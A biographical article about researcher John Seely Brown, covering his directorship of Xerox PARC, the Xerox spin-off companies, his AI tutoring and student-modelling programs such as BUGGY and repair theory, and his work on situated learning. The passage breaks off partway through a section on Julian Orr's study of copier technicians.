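# John Seely Brown: career and work, from artificial intelligence research to Xerox PARC and after

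## Education, posts and honours, and ten years as director of Xerox PARC

John Seely Brown (born 1940) is an American researcher who started out in artificial intelligence. From 1990 to 2000 he directed the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), one of the best-known industrial laboratories in the world, which the copier company Xerox founded in California in 1970. People in education know him better for a 1989 paper on how learning depends on its setting, and business readers for *The Social Life of Information* (2000), which he wrote with Paul Duguid.

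### Education and posts

Brown earned his first degree, in mathematics and physics, from Brown University in 1962. He then earned a master's in mathematics and a doctorate in computer and communication sciences at the University of Michigan. Sources disagree on the year of the doctorate. *About John Seely Brown*, on his website, gives 1970, and later biographies repeat that date, but *Selective Bibliography* (Gelfand, 2007) lists the dissertation under 1972. Julia Gelfand compiled the bibliography as a librarian at the University of California, Irvine, where Brown taught early in his career and co-wrote technical reports in 1972 and 1973.

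From Irvine he moved to Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in 1978 to PARC, where he stayed for 24 years. He was director for ten of them, though sources disagree. Gill (2001), in *Technology, Society, and the Future*, gives 1990 to 2000. Transliteracies' *John Seely Brown*, a 2005 biography, has him in the post for twelve years up to June 2000, which would mean a start in 1988, and CRN's *John Seely Brown* (2004) also has him as director for half of his 24 years. The twelve-year figure may come from counting 1990 to 2002, when he held one or both of his senior jobs. Emery (2024), in *Board Member Highlight*, gives 1990 to 2000 but in the next sentence has "more than two decades as head of Xerox PARC", which looks like a miscopying of Brown's own website, where the phrase is more than two decades *at* PARC.

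In 1992 he also became chief scientist of Xerox as a whole. He held both jobs for eight years and remained chief scientist until April 2002, according to *John Seely Brown* by CASBS, Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. He then became a visiting scholar at the University of Southern California and, later, independent co-chairman of the Center for the Edge, a Silicon Valley research group at the consulting firm Deloitte. CASBS now describes the Deloitte post in the past tense.

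Brown wrote much of his research with co-authors, a few of them repeatedly. Richard Burton, who was already writing with him at Irvine, built tutoring programs with him through the 1970s. Kurt VanLehn worked with him on a theory of the mistakes pupils make in arithmetic, and Johan de Kleer on how a computer might reason about physical devices without exact numbers. Brown, Duguid and the cognitive scientist Allan Collins wrote the 1989 paper on learning. Duguid was Brown's main co-author in the 1990s, on essays about organisations and information. From about 2001 his main co-author was John Hagel, a business strategist, and the subject shifted to how companies should organise themselves.

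### PARC and the job of running it

Xerox set up PARC because its chief executive, Peter McColough, wanted to move the company beyond copiers and into what he called "the architecture of information". By the 1990s it was one of four Xerox research centres, and small by the company's standards. *Xerox PARC*, a set of slides Brown used for later talks, gives its size in about 1995 as 325 people and its budget as about $55 million, a third of one per cent of Xerox's revenue. According to *Putting Ideas to Work*, in strategy+business, Xerox was spending $1.6 billion a year on research and development in the late 1990s, so PARC accounted for three or four per cent of that spending. Brown thought the small budget was useful because headquarters could treat it almost as a rounding error, which meant that PARC did not need "adult supervision" and its researchers were free to fail.

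As director, Brown reported directly to Xerox's chairman, Paul Allaire. His staff ranged from physicists and materials scientists to linguists and anthropologists, and he liked to keep each laboratory at about 45 people. In strategy+business' *An Interview with John Seely Brown* (1999), he called the work "pioneering research". Staff looked for the root of problems that mattered to Xerox and left improving existing products to the business divisions. As chief scientist, he also helped set corporate strategy and took part in the decision to present Xerox as "The Document Company".

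Much of Brown's work in both jobs was getting the rest of Xerox interested in research. Brown (1997), in *Changing the Game of Corporate Research*, recalls yearly "gap closure" meetings at which researchers and division heads fought over turf. A monthly board of division presidents and research managers replaced these meetings. Brown thought the board was necessary but too formal to change anybody's mind, so PARC tried other methods. Scientists filmed themselves acting out an office day with a new technology, then showed the film to a senior executive and asked him to add a scene of his own. Brown called these methods "relatively slight" and did not claim that they had changed how the corporation thought.

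### Before 1990 and after

The inventions that made PARC famous predate Brown's directorship, and most predate his arrival in 1978. Researchers there built the Alto, an experimental desktop computer with a graphical screen, in the early 1970s. Robert Metcalfe's Ethernet, a way of linking the computers in a building, was running at PARC by 1975. In 1977 Xerox released a fast laser printer based on PARC's work. The Star, the office computer that brought windows and icons to market, followed in 1981, when Brown was still a researcher at PARC.

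The best-known work from Brown's decade as director is ubiquitous computing, the attempt to move computers off the desk and into walls, notepads and badges until people stop noticing them. Even this began before he became director. Weiser, Gold and Brown, in *The origins of ubiquitous computing research at PARC in the late 1980s*, trace it to a proposal for wall-sized displays in late 1987 and to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's group at PARC, which was studying how people used technology. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist, started the programme in early 1988.

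Under Brown, PARC staff built a whiteboard-sized computer (the LiveBoard), a book-sized one (the ParcPad) and a palm-sized one (the ParcTab), connected by a network that tracked each device's location and owner. By 1994 they were using the system every day. They also ran into a problem they did not solve. If computers are everywhere and out of sight, people cannot easily tell where information is flowing or which device controls what. Newspapers called this a privacy problem, but Weiser and his colleagues thought the real issue was control.

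Brown contributed to the theory with the idea of calm technology. Weiser and Brown (1995) distinguish the centre of a person's attention from its periphery, meaning whatever the person is attuned to without attending to it. A driver, for example, ignores the sound of the engine until it changes, and then notices at once. They define calm technology as technology that moves easily from the periphery to the centre and back. They argue that this should be calming because people can keep track of more things if most of them stay in the periphery, and gain control of a thing when they can bring it to the centre. Their favourite example is the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. Eight feet of plastic cord hung from a small motor in the ceiling, which twitched with each bit of data that passed along a nearby network cable. When the network was busy, the cord whirled and hummed, so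 people in the offices around it could tell without looking at a screen.

The idea is attractive, but Weiser and Brown supported it only with examples and did not test whether anybody near the string worked better or felt calmer. They admitted that their thoughts were incomplete and "perhaps even a bit confused". Brown was bolder by 1999, when he wrongly predicted to strategy+business that personal computers would be gone from offices within five years.

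Another line of work, called smart matter, relied on micro-electromechanical systems (MEMS), which are microscopic machines made with methods borrowed from chip manufacture. PARC had structural beams that sensed the first waves of buckling and cancelled them, which made the beams several times stronger. In 1999, Brown was still "dreaming about" a silent printer built from a million micromachines. PARC engineers also worked on reconfigurable robots, which consist of small modules and can change their own shape.

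Rich Gold managed PARC's artist-in-residence programme, which paired artists who worked in new media with researchers who used the same media, often for different ends. Brown emphasized the programme in his talks on how the laboratory worked, and wrote the introduction to a book about it in 1999. Jack Whalen, a sociologist at PARC, told CRN that Brown was also the first to bring in social scientists who went out with a notebook to study the world. Suchman's group was at work before 1990, so if Whalen is right, Brown did this as a researcher, before he became director.

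### What Xerox earned, and Brown's answer to the critics

Because of the laser printer, the usual story that Xerox threw PARC's inventions away is at least half wrong as a claim about money. Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander gave that story a lasting title with their book *Fumbling the Future*. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002), in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, describe laser printing as a large and profitable new business for Xerox. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell, in a passage quoted on the engineering history site ETHW, says it earned billions, enough to pay for everything else at PARC many times over. Weiser (1994), in *Building Invisible Interfaces*, told an audience that PARC's research was in every Xerox product, "including toner". None of these writers provides financial accounts to support the claims, and Weiser was a PARC manager.

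The losses are easier to see because they became other people's companies. The business scholar Henry Chesbrough traced 35 companies that came out of Xerox's research centres in the twenty years from 1979. He counted only new legal entities that used technology a Xerox centre had worked on for at least a year and that took at least one Xerox researcher with them. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom tell the story of six of these companies.

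| Company | Began | Product | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com | 1979 | Ethernet equipment | Worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
| Metaphor | 1982 | Database queries for non-programmers | Sold to IBM in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
| Adobe | 1983 | PostScript, a language for printing pages | Worth more than $15 billion in June 2000 |
| SynOptics | 1985 | Faster networks over existing wiring | Commercial success |
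| Documentum | 1990 | Document management software | Worth $323 million after its first day of trading in 1996 |
| LiveWorks | 1992 | The LiveBoard | Closed after losing tens of millions of dollars |

Xerox was worth about $13 billion in June 2000, less than either 3Com or Adobe. It had licensed the Ethernet patents to Metcalfe for $1,000. But 3Com and Adobe both grew out of PARC long before Brown became director. Of the two companies from his decade, LiveWorks failed, while Xerox held more than 30 per cent of Documentum when it went public, a stake worth roughly $100 million.

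Chesbrough and Rosenbloom think the companies' business models decided these outcomes. Xerox sold complete systems of its own design through its own sales force. Metaphor and LiveWorks did the same and failed, while 3Com, Adobe and SynOptics ended up selling one component that worked with other firms' machines. The researchers picked these six cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases cannot test it, and the full sample of 35 firms is better evidence. In *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, Chesbrough (2003) found that companies with more venture capitalists on the board did better financially, and those with a Xerox insider as chief executive did worse. Companies also tended to do worse when Xerox's first stake was larger, which Chesbrough blames on how Xerox managed them and not on the shareholding itself. These are only correlations, and venture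 capitalists may have picked the more promising firms. Still, they cast doubt on the scheme Xerox adopted in 1996, under which it typically kept 80 per cent of each new company.

Brown answered the critics more than once, and his answers differ. In the 1997 chapter he argues that Xerox invented distributed computing, in which people at separate machines work together over a network, and not the personal computer. Xerox's mistake was to overlook how customers buy. A Macintosh cost a couple of thousand dollars, whereas a first Xerox installation in 1982, with a few workstations, servers and a network, cost a quarter of a million. The installation was also meant for a way of working that no office yet had.

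Two years later Brown told strategy+business that "we did capitalize on all that technology". In the early 1980s, when Japanese firms were taking its market, Xerox put PARC's networking and computing inside its copiers, and Brown believed this had helped to save the company. He said Xerox could not have competed with those firms and started a computer business at the same time.

The second answer is stronger because it acknowledges the loss and explains it. The first depends a good deal on definitions, because the Alto was a computer for one person even when it was networked. Brown seems to have felt the difficulty himself. On a later slide, he asked why Xerox failed to grasp the significance of the PC when Steve Jobs of Apple "got it in a nano second".

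### Honours and boards

Brown's first honours came in the fields of his early research. In 1990, the year he took over PARC, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) made him a fellow and the National Academy of Education made him a member. The Industrial Research Institute recognised his work as a manager in 1998 with its medal for technological innovation. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2009 under computer sciences, though its citation focuses on how he broadened corporate research to include organisational learning and MEMS. CASBS counts eleven honorary doctorates between 2000 and 2019, in several disciplines, including economics from London Business School, design from the Illinois Institute of Technology and public policy from the Pardee RAND Graduate School.

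Brown has also sat on many boards. According to Gelfand, he joined those of the glass maker Corning in 1995 and Amazon in 2004. He also became a trustee of the non-profits In-Q-Tel, in 1999, and the MacArthur Foundation, in 2000. In-Q-Tel invests in new technology for American intelligence agencies, and the Central Intelligence Agency gave him its Director's Award in December 2001 for his work there.

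## Computer programs that model how people learn and make mistakes

Brown's research in artificial intelligence began at Michigan with computer simulations of how people perceive and learn. Gelfand lists three papers from 1966 and 1967 that Brown wrote with John Gyr and others. Two are about simulating perception and motor skills. The third is about induction, which is inferring a general rule from examples, and relates models of it to the stages of mental growth that the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described in children.

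In his dissertation, *A Symbiotic Theory Formation System* (1972), Brown turned to programs that do the induction themselves. *Steps Toward Automatic Theory Formation* (1973) briefly describes what is probably the same system or its direct successor. The program started from tables, each listing the pairs of things that stand in some relation. For example, one table might list who is whose parent, another who is whose grandparent, and a third who is married to whom. The program first looked for every way of defining each relation in terms of the others, so here it would find that a grandparent is a parent's parent. It then looked for the smallest set of relations from which it could define all the rest, here parenthood and marriage. Finally, it looked for regularities in how those few relations combine, such as that a parent's spouse is also a parent, and turned them into rules of inference.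 These rules depend on what is in the tables, and the last one would fail if they included a stepfather who was not listed as a parent.

Brown designed the system to study how question-answering programs might build their own theories. By 1973 he was extending it to help social scientists explore their data. He used "symbiotic" to describe this partnership between a researcher and a program.

### SOPHIE, a tutor for finding faults

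At BBN in the mid-1970s, Brown and Burton used the idea of a program that reasons about evidence to build an electronics tutor, SOPHIE. It gave the student a simulated power supply with a fault. The student typed requests for measurements in ordinary English, read the results and proposed a cause for the fault.

When a student proposed a fault, SOPHIE put it into its own simulation of the circuit, repeated the measurements the student had already taken, and compared the two sets of numbers. If the student had measured a normal output voltage and then blamed a transistor whose failure would have cut the output to zero, the program could cite that measurement as the reason the guess was wrong. A guess that fitted every measurement so far was reasonable, even if it later proved wrong. The student therefore got feedback on the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and nobody had to write out the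 possible wrong answers in advance.

De Kleer worked with Brown on a third version of SOPHIE, and Gelfand lists their account of it in a 1992 collection of readings on automated diagnosis. SOPHIE had a detailed model of the circuit and could detect when a student's hypothesis conflicted with the evidence, but it did not model why the student believed that hypothesis.

### BUGGY and the idea of a bug

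In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (1977), Brown, Burton and colleagues wrote that they had so far concentrated on giving tutoring programs enough expertise to answer questions and criticise a student's work. A good human tutor can also work out from a few wrong answers what the student has misunderstood. The usual statistical models of learners did not help, because a few numbers, such as the chance of getting the next question right, cannot describe a misconception that nobody has listed beforehand. The Advanced Research Projects Agency and research bodies of the American army, navy and air force funded the work, hoping to use it to train people in practical skills. Brown and Burton chose school mathematics because they could model its procedures exactly.

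In an example from Brown and his colleagues, a pupil added 328 and 917 and got 1,345 instead of 1,245. He added the units correctly, writing 5 and carrying 1, and used the carried 1 in the tens column. But he never cleared the carry, so he added it again in the hundreds. The researchers point out that this could easily happen to a child who counts carries on his fingers and forgets to bend them back.

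Another boy's teacher had thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic was random. The researchers thought so too until they noticed how many ones his answers contained. When a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the units digit. Given a word problem about a family that had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 to go, he correctly decided to add but got 3,191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he could not do word problems either. He made the same mistake in multiplication. The researchers concluded that pupils are "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedure.

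BUGGY, the program they built on this idea, represents a skill as a network of smaller procedures. Subtraction, for example, uses procedures for moving from column to column, comparing two digits, borrowing, and finding the difference. The network can hold faulty versions of a procedure alongside the correct one. To diagnose a pupil, the program swaps in a faulty version, works through the pupil's test, and compares its answers with the pupil's. Because one skill can use another, a single faulty procedure can explain errors in both, as it did with the boy's addition and multiplication.

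The correct answer to 671 − 28 is 643. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger, whichever is on top, works out 8 − 1 = 7 and 7 − 2 = 5, brings down the 6 and writes 657. The catalogue name for this bug is Smaller-From-Larger. Someone who knows the bug can predict the pupil's wrong answers digit by digit. A teacher might say that the pupil has trouble with borrowing, which is true but only enough to predict which problems the pupil will get wrong.

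Brown and Burton also made BUGGY into a game for trainee teachers. The computer played a pupil with a hidden bug, and the players set it problems until they thought they could predict its answers. Choosing problems that reveal a bug can be difficult. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes a pupil who skips over a zero when borrowing. The pupil's method gives 98 instead of 188 for 305 − 117, but correctly gives 198 for 315 − 117. A test without zeros in the right places would miss this bug. The same pupil had a second bug, writing 4 for 4 − 4, so a program that tried one bug at a time could not have accounted for the whole test.

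In 1978 Brown and Burton reported a trial of the diagnostic system on 20,000 test items from 1,300 schoolchildren. Burton later automated the analysis further in a program called DEBUGGY, and over the following years the group used both systems to analyze thousands of pupils' tests. They accepted that a bug existed only if it could generate a whole test's answers, which makes it unlikely that the bugs are accidental patterns in careless work. Most of the bugs are rare, however. By 1980 the catalogue for subtraction alone listed 89 bugs, of which only about a dozen were common enough for the researchers to compare their frequencies reliably.

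After diagnosing a student's mistake, a tutor still has to decide what to do next. In their work on computer coaching, Burton and Brown argued that a mistake is useful when the student can notice the bad result, find its cause and correct it. They called such a mistake a constructive bug. When the student lacks the information to learn from a mistake in this way, the coach's job is to supply it and let the student make the correction.

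### Repair theory

BUGGY could show that a pupil's answers fitted the bug Smaller-From-Larger, but it could not explain the bug, which somebody had put into its catalogue. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) tried to explain why children have these bugs and not others. Pupils do not learn them from teachers, so they must invent them. Brown and VanLehn proposed that a pupil who gets stuck improvises a way to carry on, whereas a computer program would stop.

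They wrote correct subtraction as twelve rules and had a computer delete one at a time. Each deletion stands for something the pupil has not learned or has forgotten. Deleting rules was a convenient way to produce incomplete procedures, and they did not claim that a child first knows a rule and then loses it. A pupil following an incomplete procedure often reaches an impasse, a step he believes he cannot carry out. He then tries a repair, drawn from a short list of general tactics that people might use on any problem.

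If a pupil is missing the rule for when to borrow, he reaches an impasse at once on 671 − 28, because he cannot take 8 from 1. Four repairs to this impasse lead to four bugs that the researchers had seen in real pupils.

| Repair | What the pupil does in the units column | Name of the bug | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the step | Leaves it blank | Blank-Instead-of-Borrow | 65 and a gap |
| Quit | Abandons the problem | Doesn't-Borrow | None |
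| Swap the digits | Takes 1 from 8 | Smaller-From-Larger | 657 |
| Go back to counting | Counts down from 1 and stops at 0 | Zero-Instead-of-Borrow | 650 |

A pupil who can borrow, but not from a zero, gets stuck on 305 − 167. He needs to borrow for the units column, but the tens digit is 0, so he cannot take 1 from it. Suppose he skips that step but still adds ten to the 5. He writes 15 − 7 = 8 in the units column. In the tens column he borrows normally from the 3 and writes 10 − 6 = 4, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1 in the hundreds. His answer is 148 instead of 138. This bug is called Stops-Borrow-At-Zero.

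Suppose instead that he moves the borrowing one column to the left and takes 1 from the 3. He writes 8 in the units. The tens digit is still 0, so he has to borrow again, and the hundreds digit, already down to 2, drops to 1. He writes 10 − 6 = 4 and then 1 − 1 = 0, which makes 48. This error, called Borrow-Across-Zero, takes two repairs. Pupils who have watched a teacher work examples may sense that they shouldn't reduce the same digit twice, and this pupil has to ignore that feeling.

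Brown and VanLehn called such feelings critics. In the theory, a critic can stop a pupil, as here, or rule out a repair before he tries it. They needed critics because a theory that generates every conceivable error explains nothing. So they also counted it as a failure if the theory produced a star-bug, their name for a procedure so absurd that experienced diagnosticians thought no child would ever follow it. One star-bug is to borrow correctly and then leave the column blank. A critic against gaps in the answer rules this out, but it also rules out Blank-Instead-of-Borrow, a bug that real children have. They accepted the loss because switching the critic on for one bug and off for another would have let them fit any data.

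For the same reason, they required every repair to be available at every impasse. Anyone who added a repair to explain one awkward bug would then have to accept all the other procedures that repair generated. This requirement is the theory's most impressive feature, and it also makes the theory's failures easy to see.

The program generated 33 procedures. Of these, 21 were bugs that the researchers had observed, one was a star-bug, one was correct subtraction, and ten were procedures that nobody had yet seen a pupil use. When the researchers first ran the test, in September 1979, they knew of only 16 of the 21 bugs. The other five appeared in pupils' work over the next three months, so the theory had predicted some errors before anyone found them. But it did not predict 68 of the 89 bugs in the catalogue.

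Brown and VanLehn blamed the deletions and thought the repairs were adequate. The star-bug supports this view, because it came from deleting the rule that moves the pupil on to the next column. The simulated pupil could then borrow across zeros correctly but never got past the units column. In a second version, they replaced deletion with nine conditions that could interrupt the procedure, such as a zero in the top row. This raised the number of observed bugs that the theory generated to 43, but it also raised the total number of procedures to about 180, so the share that matched a known bug fell from nearly two-thirds to about a quarter. Brown and VanLehn had chosen the nine conditions to fit the data, and they refused to count the second version as part of the theory.

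### Why the bugs would not stay still

The word "bug" comes from programming, where a fault remains until somebody fixes it, but children's bugs often change. A pupil might show one bug consistently on a test and a different one, just as consistently, a few days later. Brown and VanLehn recalled that they first reacted to such data with "shock and disbelief", and concluded that the metaphor had blinded them.

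Repair theory explains why a pupil's errors can change from day to day. The gap in the pupil's knowledge stays the same, but the pupil can fill it with a different repair each time. The child who writes 148 for 305 − 167 on Monday may write 48 on Wednesday, because both answers come from the same impasse. The theory also implies that a bug should change only into others that repair the same impasse. In 1980 the evidence for this was anecdotal. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reports that he later found some of the predicted patterns, and reproduces a test on which one pupil used three different repairs to a single impasse, one of which happened to give correct answers. If this account is right, a teacher who corrects only the visible error may find another in its place, since the pupil still does not know what to do at that point.

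The theory still had to explain where the gaps come from, and VanLehn looked for the answer in the order of school lessons. Some pupils always borrow from the leftmost column, so they work out 365 − 109 as 166 instead of 256. Every textbook in his sample introduced borrowing with two-column problems, in which the leftmost column is also the column immediately to the left of the one being subtracted. Pupils cannot tell from these examples which of the two descriptions is the rule. VanLehn calls the bug moderately common, with six cases among 375 pupils who had bugs. His explanation is convincing because it identifies a feature of the textbooks that would cause the mistake.

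VanLehn built this idea into a large program that learned procedures from sequences of lessons, and compared the results with data from several thousand pupils. In the 1983 report he thanked Brown for "ten new ideas every time I talked with him". He also revised the catalogue, putting the number of subtraction bugs at 76, and cited other researchers who had found 68 in the addition of fractions and 57 in sums with negative numbers. These counts show that bugs occur outside subtraction, but not that repair theory can predict them there. Brown and VanLehn had not tried to do that when they published the theory.

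Arithmetic was also a favourable case, because most pupils treat written calculation as pushing around symbols that mean almost nothing to them. VanLehn chose it partly for this reason, since it spared him from modelling everything else a child knows. But a theory that works for meaningless procedures may not carry over to skills that people understand. The tests were also artificial because pupils could not ask for help. In class, a stuck pupil can ask the teacher or look at a worked example. VanLehn suggested in 1987 that much of the learning happens then, as the pupil turns the help into a new piece of procedure and inserts it where he got stuck. He called the idea mostly speculation and had not yet written a program to test it. By then Brown was moving towards the study of learning in its social setting.

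### Machines that reason about devices, and machines that discover

Brown also worked with de Kleer on the rough understanding that lets an engineer say what a device will do without calculating anything. Their main paper, *A Qualitative Physics Based on Confluences* (1984), replaces numbers with three signs, for rising, steady and falling. A confluence is an equation between such signs. For a valve it is ∂P + ∂A − ∂Q = 0, where P is the pressure across the valve, A is the area of the opening, Q is the flow, and ∂ means the direction in which each is changing. If the pressure rises and the opening stays the same, the flow must rise. If the pressure rises while the opening shrinks, the signs do not determine what the flow will do, and the program has to keep all three possibilities. This ambiguity comes from doing without numbers, and it multiplies as a device gets more complicated. De Kleer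 and Brown also held that the description of a part must not assume that the whole device works. A rule that current flows when a switch is closed breaks this principle because it assumes that the rest of the circuit is sound, which a program looking for faults cannot do.

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had built a program called AM that started from simple ideas about sets, searched for interesting mathematics, and arrived at numbers and then primes. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat attributes AM's power to a large body of heuristics, rules of thumb that steered it towards promising topics and experiments. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attributed much of its success to the programming language, Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering old ones. For instance, the test for whether two lists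 are equal compares them item by item. Deleting the part that compares the items leaves a test for whether the lists have the same length, which is nearly the idea of number. Small changes to a Lisp program often produce sensible mathematics because the language is so close to mathematics. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was meant to discover new heuristics as well, but a heuristic took a long piece of Lisp, and a random change usually turned it into nonsense. Lenat had to invent a notation that broke heuristics into small parts before changes to them were likely to mean anything. The success of such a discovery program therefore depends partly on a person's choice of notation. Repair theory depended on a similar choice, since VanLehn tried many ways of dividing subtraction into rules and kept the one that best predicted children's mistakes.

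## Field studies of learning and work

The arithmetic studies gave Brown reason to doubt his own teaching method. A tutoring program could find the faulty step in a pupil's work, but a pupil who had learned the correct procedure might still not know when to use it.

Research at PARC raised a similar doubt about adults. In 1983 Lucy Suchman, then an intern there, filmed people using a copier that Xerox considered easy to operate. In one video, the linguist Ronald Kaplan and Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, tried for more than an hour and a half to copy an article and failed. The writer Stewart Brand, in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, recounts that when Brown played the video at headquarters, an angry manager asked whether he had found the two men on the loading dock. Kaplan and Newell had plenty of general knowledge but no experience with this machine, and its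 instructions did not make up for that.

### Knowledge and its setting

In *Situated Cognition and the Culture of Learning* (1989), Brown, Collins and Duguid argue that knowledge is "situated", meaning that it is partly a product of the activity, setting and culture in which people learn and use it. They compare concepts to tools. Someone may own a pocket knife with a device for removing stones from horses' hooves, and talk sensibly about hooves and stones, yet not know what to do with a limping horse. Pupils may likewise not know how to use a formula in practice, and because they can still pass exams with it, neither they nor their teachers may notice.

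Brown and his co-authors take one example from the anthropologist Jean Lave, who studied how people use arithmetic in daily life. A man in a Weight Watchers class was allowed two-thirds of a cup of cottage cheese and had to serve himself three-quarters of that amount. He muttered that he had taken a calculus course, thought for a while, and then filled a measuring cup two-thirds full. He tipped the cheese onto a board, patted it into a circle, cut it into quarters and took one away. He never worked out that 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Brown and his co-authors admire this solution because he used the cup, the board and the knife to do part of the thinking.

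The man's solution was clever, but if he had done the multiplication, he could have just filled the cup to the half mark. That method would also have worked for milk, which can't be patted into a circle.

The paper also uses research by George Miller and Patricia Gildea on vocabulary. An average 17-year-old has learned about 5,000 words a year by listening, talking and reading. Lessons based on dictionary definitions can cover at most 200 a year, and they lead pupils to write sentences such as "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup." The comparison of rates is not entirely fair, because it sets all of a child's waking hours against a small part of the school timetable. The pupil's sentence is better evidence, because the pupil had learned a definition and still could not use the word.

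Brown and colleagues call their argument "deliberately speculative", but they conclude that embedding learning in authentic situations is essential, not just useful. By "authentic" they mean the ordinary practices of people who use the knowledge, such as mathematicians or historians. They reach this conclusion largely through an analogy with language. Nobody can interpret "here" or "now" without knowing the situation. They suggest that all words are a little like this, and then that all knowledge is. Their examples make the analogy plausible for some knowledge, but are too few to establish it for all knowledge.

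### Cognitive apprenticeship

Collins worked at BBN, Brown's old employer. With Susan Newman, he and Brown developed a teaching method they called cognitive apprenticeship. An apprentice tailor can watch the master sew, and starts with a simple job that is still real work, such as ironing finished garments. A pupil cannot watch somebody think, so the teacher has to work on a problem aloud, which is called modelling. The pupils then try while the teacher coaches them and gives them temporary support, known as scaffolding. As the pupils gain confidence, the teacher withdraws the support and they work more with one another, putting their strategies into words and finding out where else those strategies apply.

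The 1989 paper describes two mathematics classes taught in this way. Alan Schoenfeld asked college students to place the digits 1 to 9 in a three-by-three square so that every row, column and diagonal had the same sum. They considered whether 9 could go in the centre. The nine digits add up to 45, so each row must make 15. With 9 in the centre, 8 would have to share a line with it, and those two already make 17. The students could also test extreme cases in other problems. They thought they were done when they had filled in the square, but Schoenfeld had them look for other magic squares and a general formula.

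Magdalene Lampert taught multiplication to fourth-graders, aged about nine or ten. They began with coin problems and then made up stories. For 12 × 4, one child proposed twelve jars with four butterflies in each. Grouping the jars into ten and two gives 40 butterflies plus 8, the same split used in the written method for long multiplication. The children shortened their own procedures until most arrived at that method, which they could justify with their stories. Unlike the stuck pupils in repair theory, a pupil who knows the reason for a step can draw on that reason when he forgets the step. Brown and his co-authors present the two classes as illustrations and do not compare their results with those of ordinary teaching.

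### The dispute over transfer

If knowledge is tied so closely to its setting, people should have trouble with transfer, the psychologists' term for using in one place what was learned in another. John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon attacked the situated view on this point in *Situated Learning and Education* (1996). Anderson's group was building tutoring programs for algebra, the kind of work Brown had left behind. Viadero's *Debate Over How Children Learn is Reignited* (1996) described the article to teachers as a pointed critique by three leading researchers.

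*A Critique of Situated Cognition*, a summary of the dispute from the Mathematical Association of America, sets out Anderson and his colleagues' evidence. Brazilian street sellers who price their goods correctly often fail similar questions at school. The researchers accepted this finding but said it showed only that street skills do not carry over to the classroom, not that a shopkeeper cannot use school arithmetic. They noted that reading plainly works in many settings. They also cited experiments in which people who had learned one text editor learned the next one faster, and the number of procedures the two editors shared predicted how much faster.

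Anderson and his colleagues recommended combining abstract teaching with concrete examples. When they brought realistic problems into high school algebra, pupils spent much of the lesson drawing tables and graphs, and little of it relating the algebra to the situation. MAA reasonably asks whether the problems or the teaching were to blame. Anderson and his colleagues also denied that learning must always take place in complex social settings. For example, members of an orchestra spend more time practising alone than together, though they need both.

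James Greeno, a psychologist at Stanford, replied in 1997 that the critics were attacking claims that supporters of the situated view did not make: that knowledge never transfers, that group work always succeeds and that practising alone is useless. Supporters studied how people take part in activities with other people and things. In their view, transfer meant taking part better in a new situation, and it depended on what the learner had become used to noticing. In Greeno's example, students shoot at targets under water. They do better if they first have a lesson on refraction, the bending of light at the surface, because they are then more likely to notice how the projectile's path seems to bend. He also distinguished abstract knowledge from general knowledge. A pupil who can manipulate symbols without knowing what they represent has learned something abstract that is of little use elsewhere.

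After Greeno's reply, neither side was defending the most extreme claim, that knowledge stays where people learn it. But he was too quick to call such claims a caricature, because the 1989 paper does say that authentic situations are essential and that success at school often has little bearing on performance elsewhere. Its examples are more moderate, since Lampert's pupils moved from stories to the standard written method, which is close to the mixture that Anderson and his colleagues recommended. The refraction lesson also fits both sides' views, because an explanation given in advance helped people in practice.

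The two sides still disagreed about how to explain transfer. Anderson's account has the advantage that researchers can count shared procedures and predict a result, while "better participation" is much harder to measure. Greeno wanted to combine the two approaches, and Anderson and his colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal.

### An institute for studying learning

In 1986 Brown and Greeno founded the Institute for Research on Learning (IRL) in Palo Alto, with a Xerox Foundation grant that David Kearns, Xerox's chief executive, had supported. George Pake, who had set up PARC, became IRL's first director. IRL was independent of Xerox but recruited from PARC, as well as from Stanford and Berkeley. Its staff included anthropologists, linguists and computer scientists.

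IRL's founders first pictured a person learning with the help of a computer. Under the anthropologists' influence, IRL came to treat learning as joining a group, and its main method became ethnography, the long, close observation of people in their usual settings. In schools, its researchers had pupils work together to design a room and its furniture, using fractions to keep the proportions right. In companies, they watched how employees learned their jobs, then advised on training, office layout and the organisation of work. Clients included Xerox, Sun Microsystems and the insurer State Farm.

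In *Stolen Knowledge*, Brown and Duguid (1996) acknowledge that teachers kept asking how to put such theories into practice. They open with a story from the poet Rabindranath Tagore. Because a great musician was determined to teach him, Tagore learned nothing from the lessons, but he casually picked up some "stolen knowledge" from having the man in the house. This kind of learning happens constantly at work but is hard to schedule in a school.

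In their 1991 book *Situated Learning*, Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger, both members of the Institute for Research on Learning, described how people learn through work. They examined apprenticeships among midwives in Yucatán, tailors in Liberia and other groups. Newcomers first watched, then did simple jobs, and gradually took on harder ones as they became members of the group. Lave and Wenger called such a group a community of practice.

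IRL relied on research grants and corporate projects after the Xerox money dwindled. Funding became scarce as the dotcom bubble burst in 2000, and IRL lost a major project and closed. Some of its education projects and staff moved to WestEd, a nonprofit research agency.

### Orr and the copier technicians

The technicians who repaired Xerox's copiers formed a community of this kind. Julian Orr, who had learned technical skills in the military, came to PARC in 1979 to look after experimental machines. By 1984, with Brown's encouragement, he was studying the technicians as an anthropologist. He first trained for three weeks on the Xerox 1075, the main copier serviced by the teams he followed. He then went with them to customers' offices and listened to them talk over meals.

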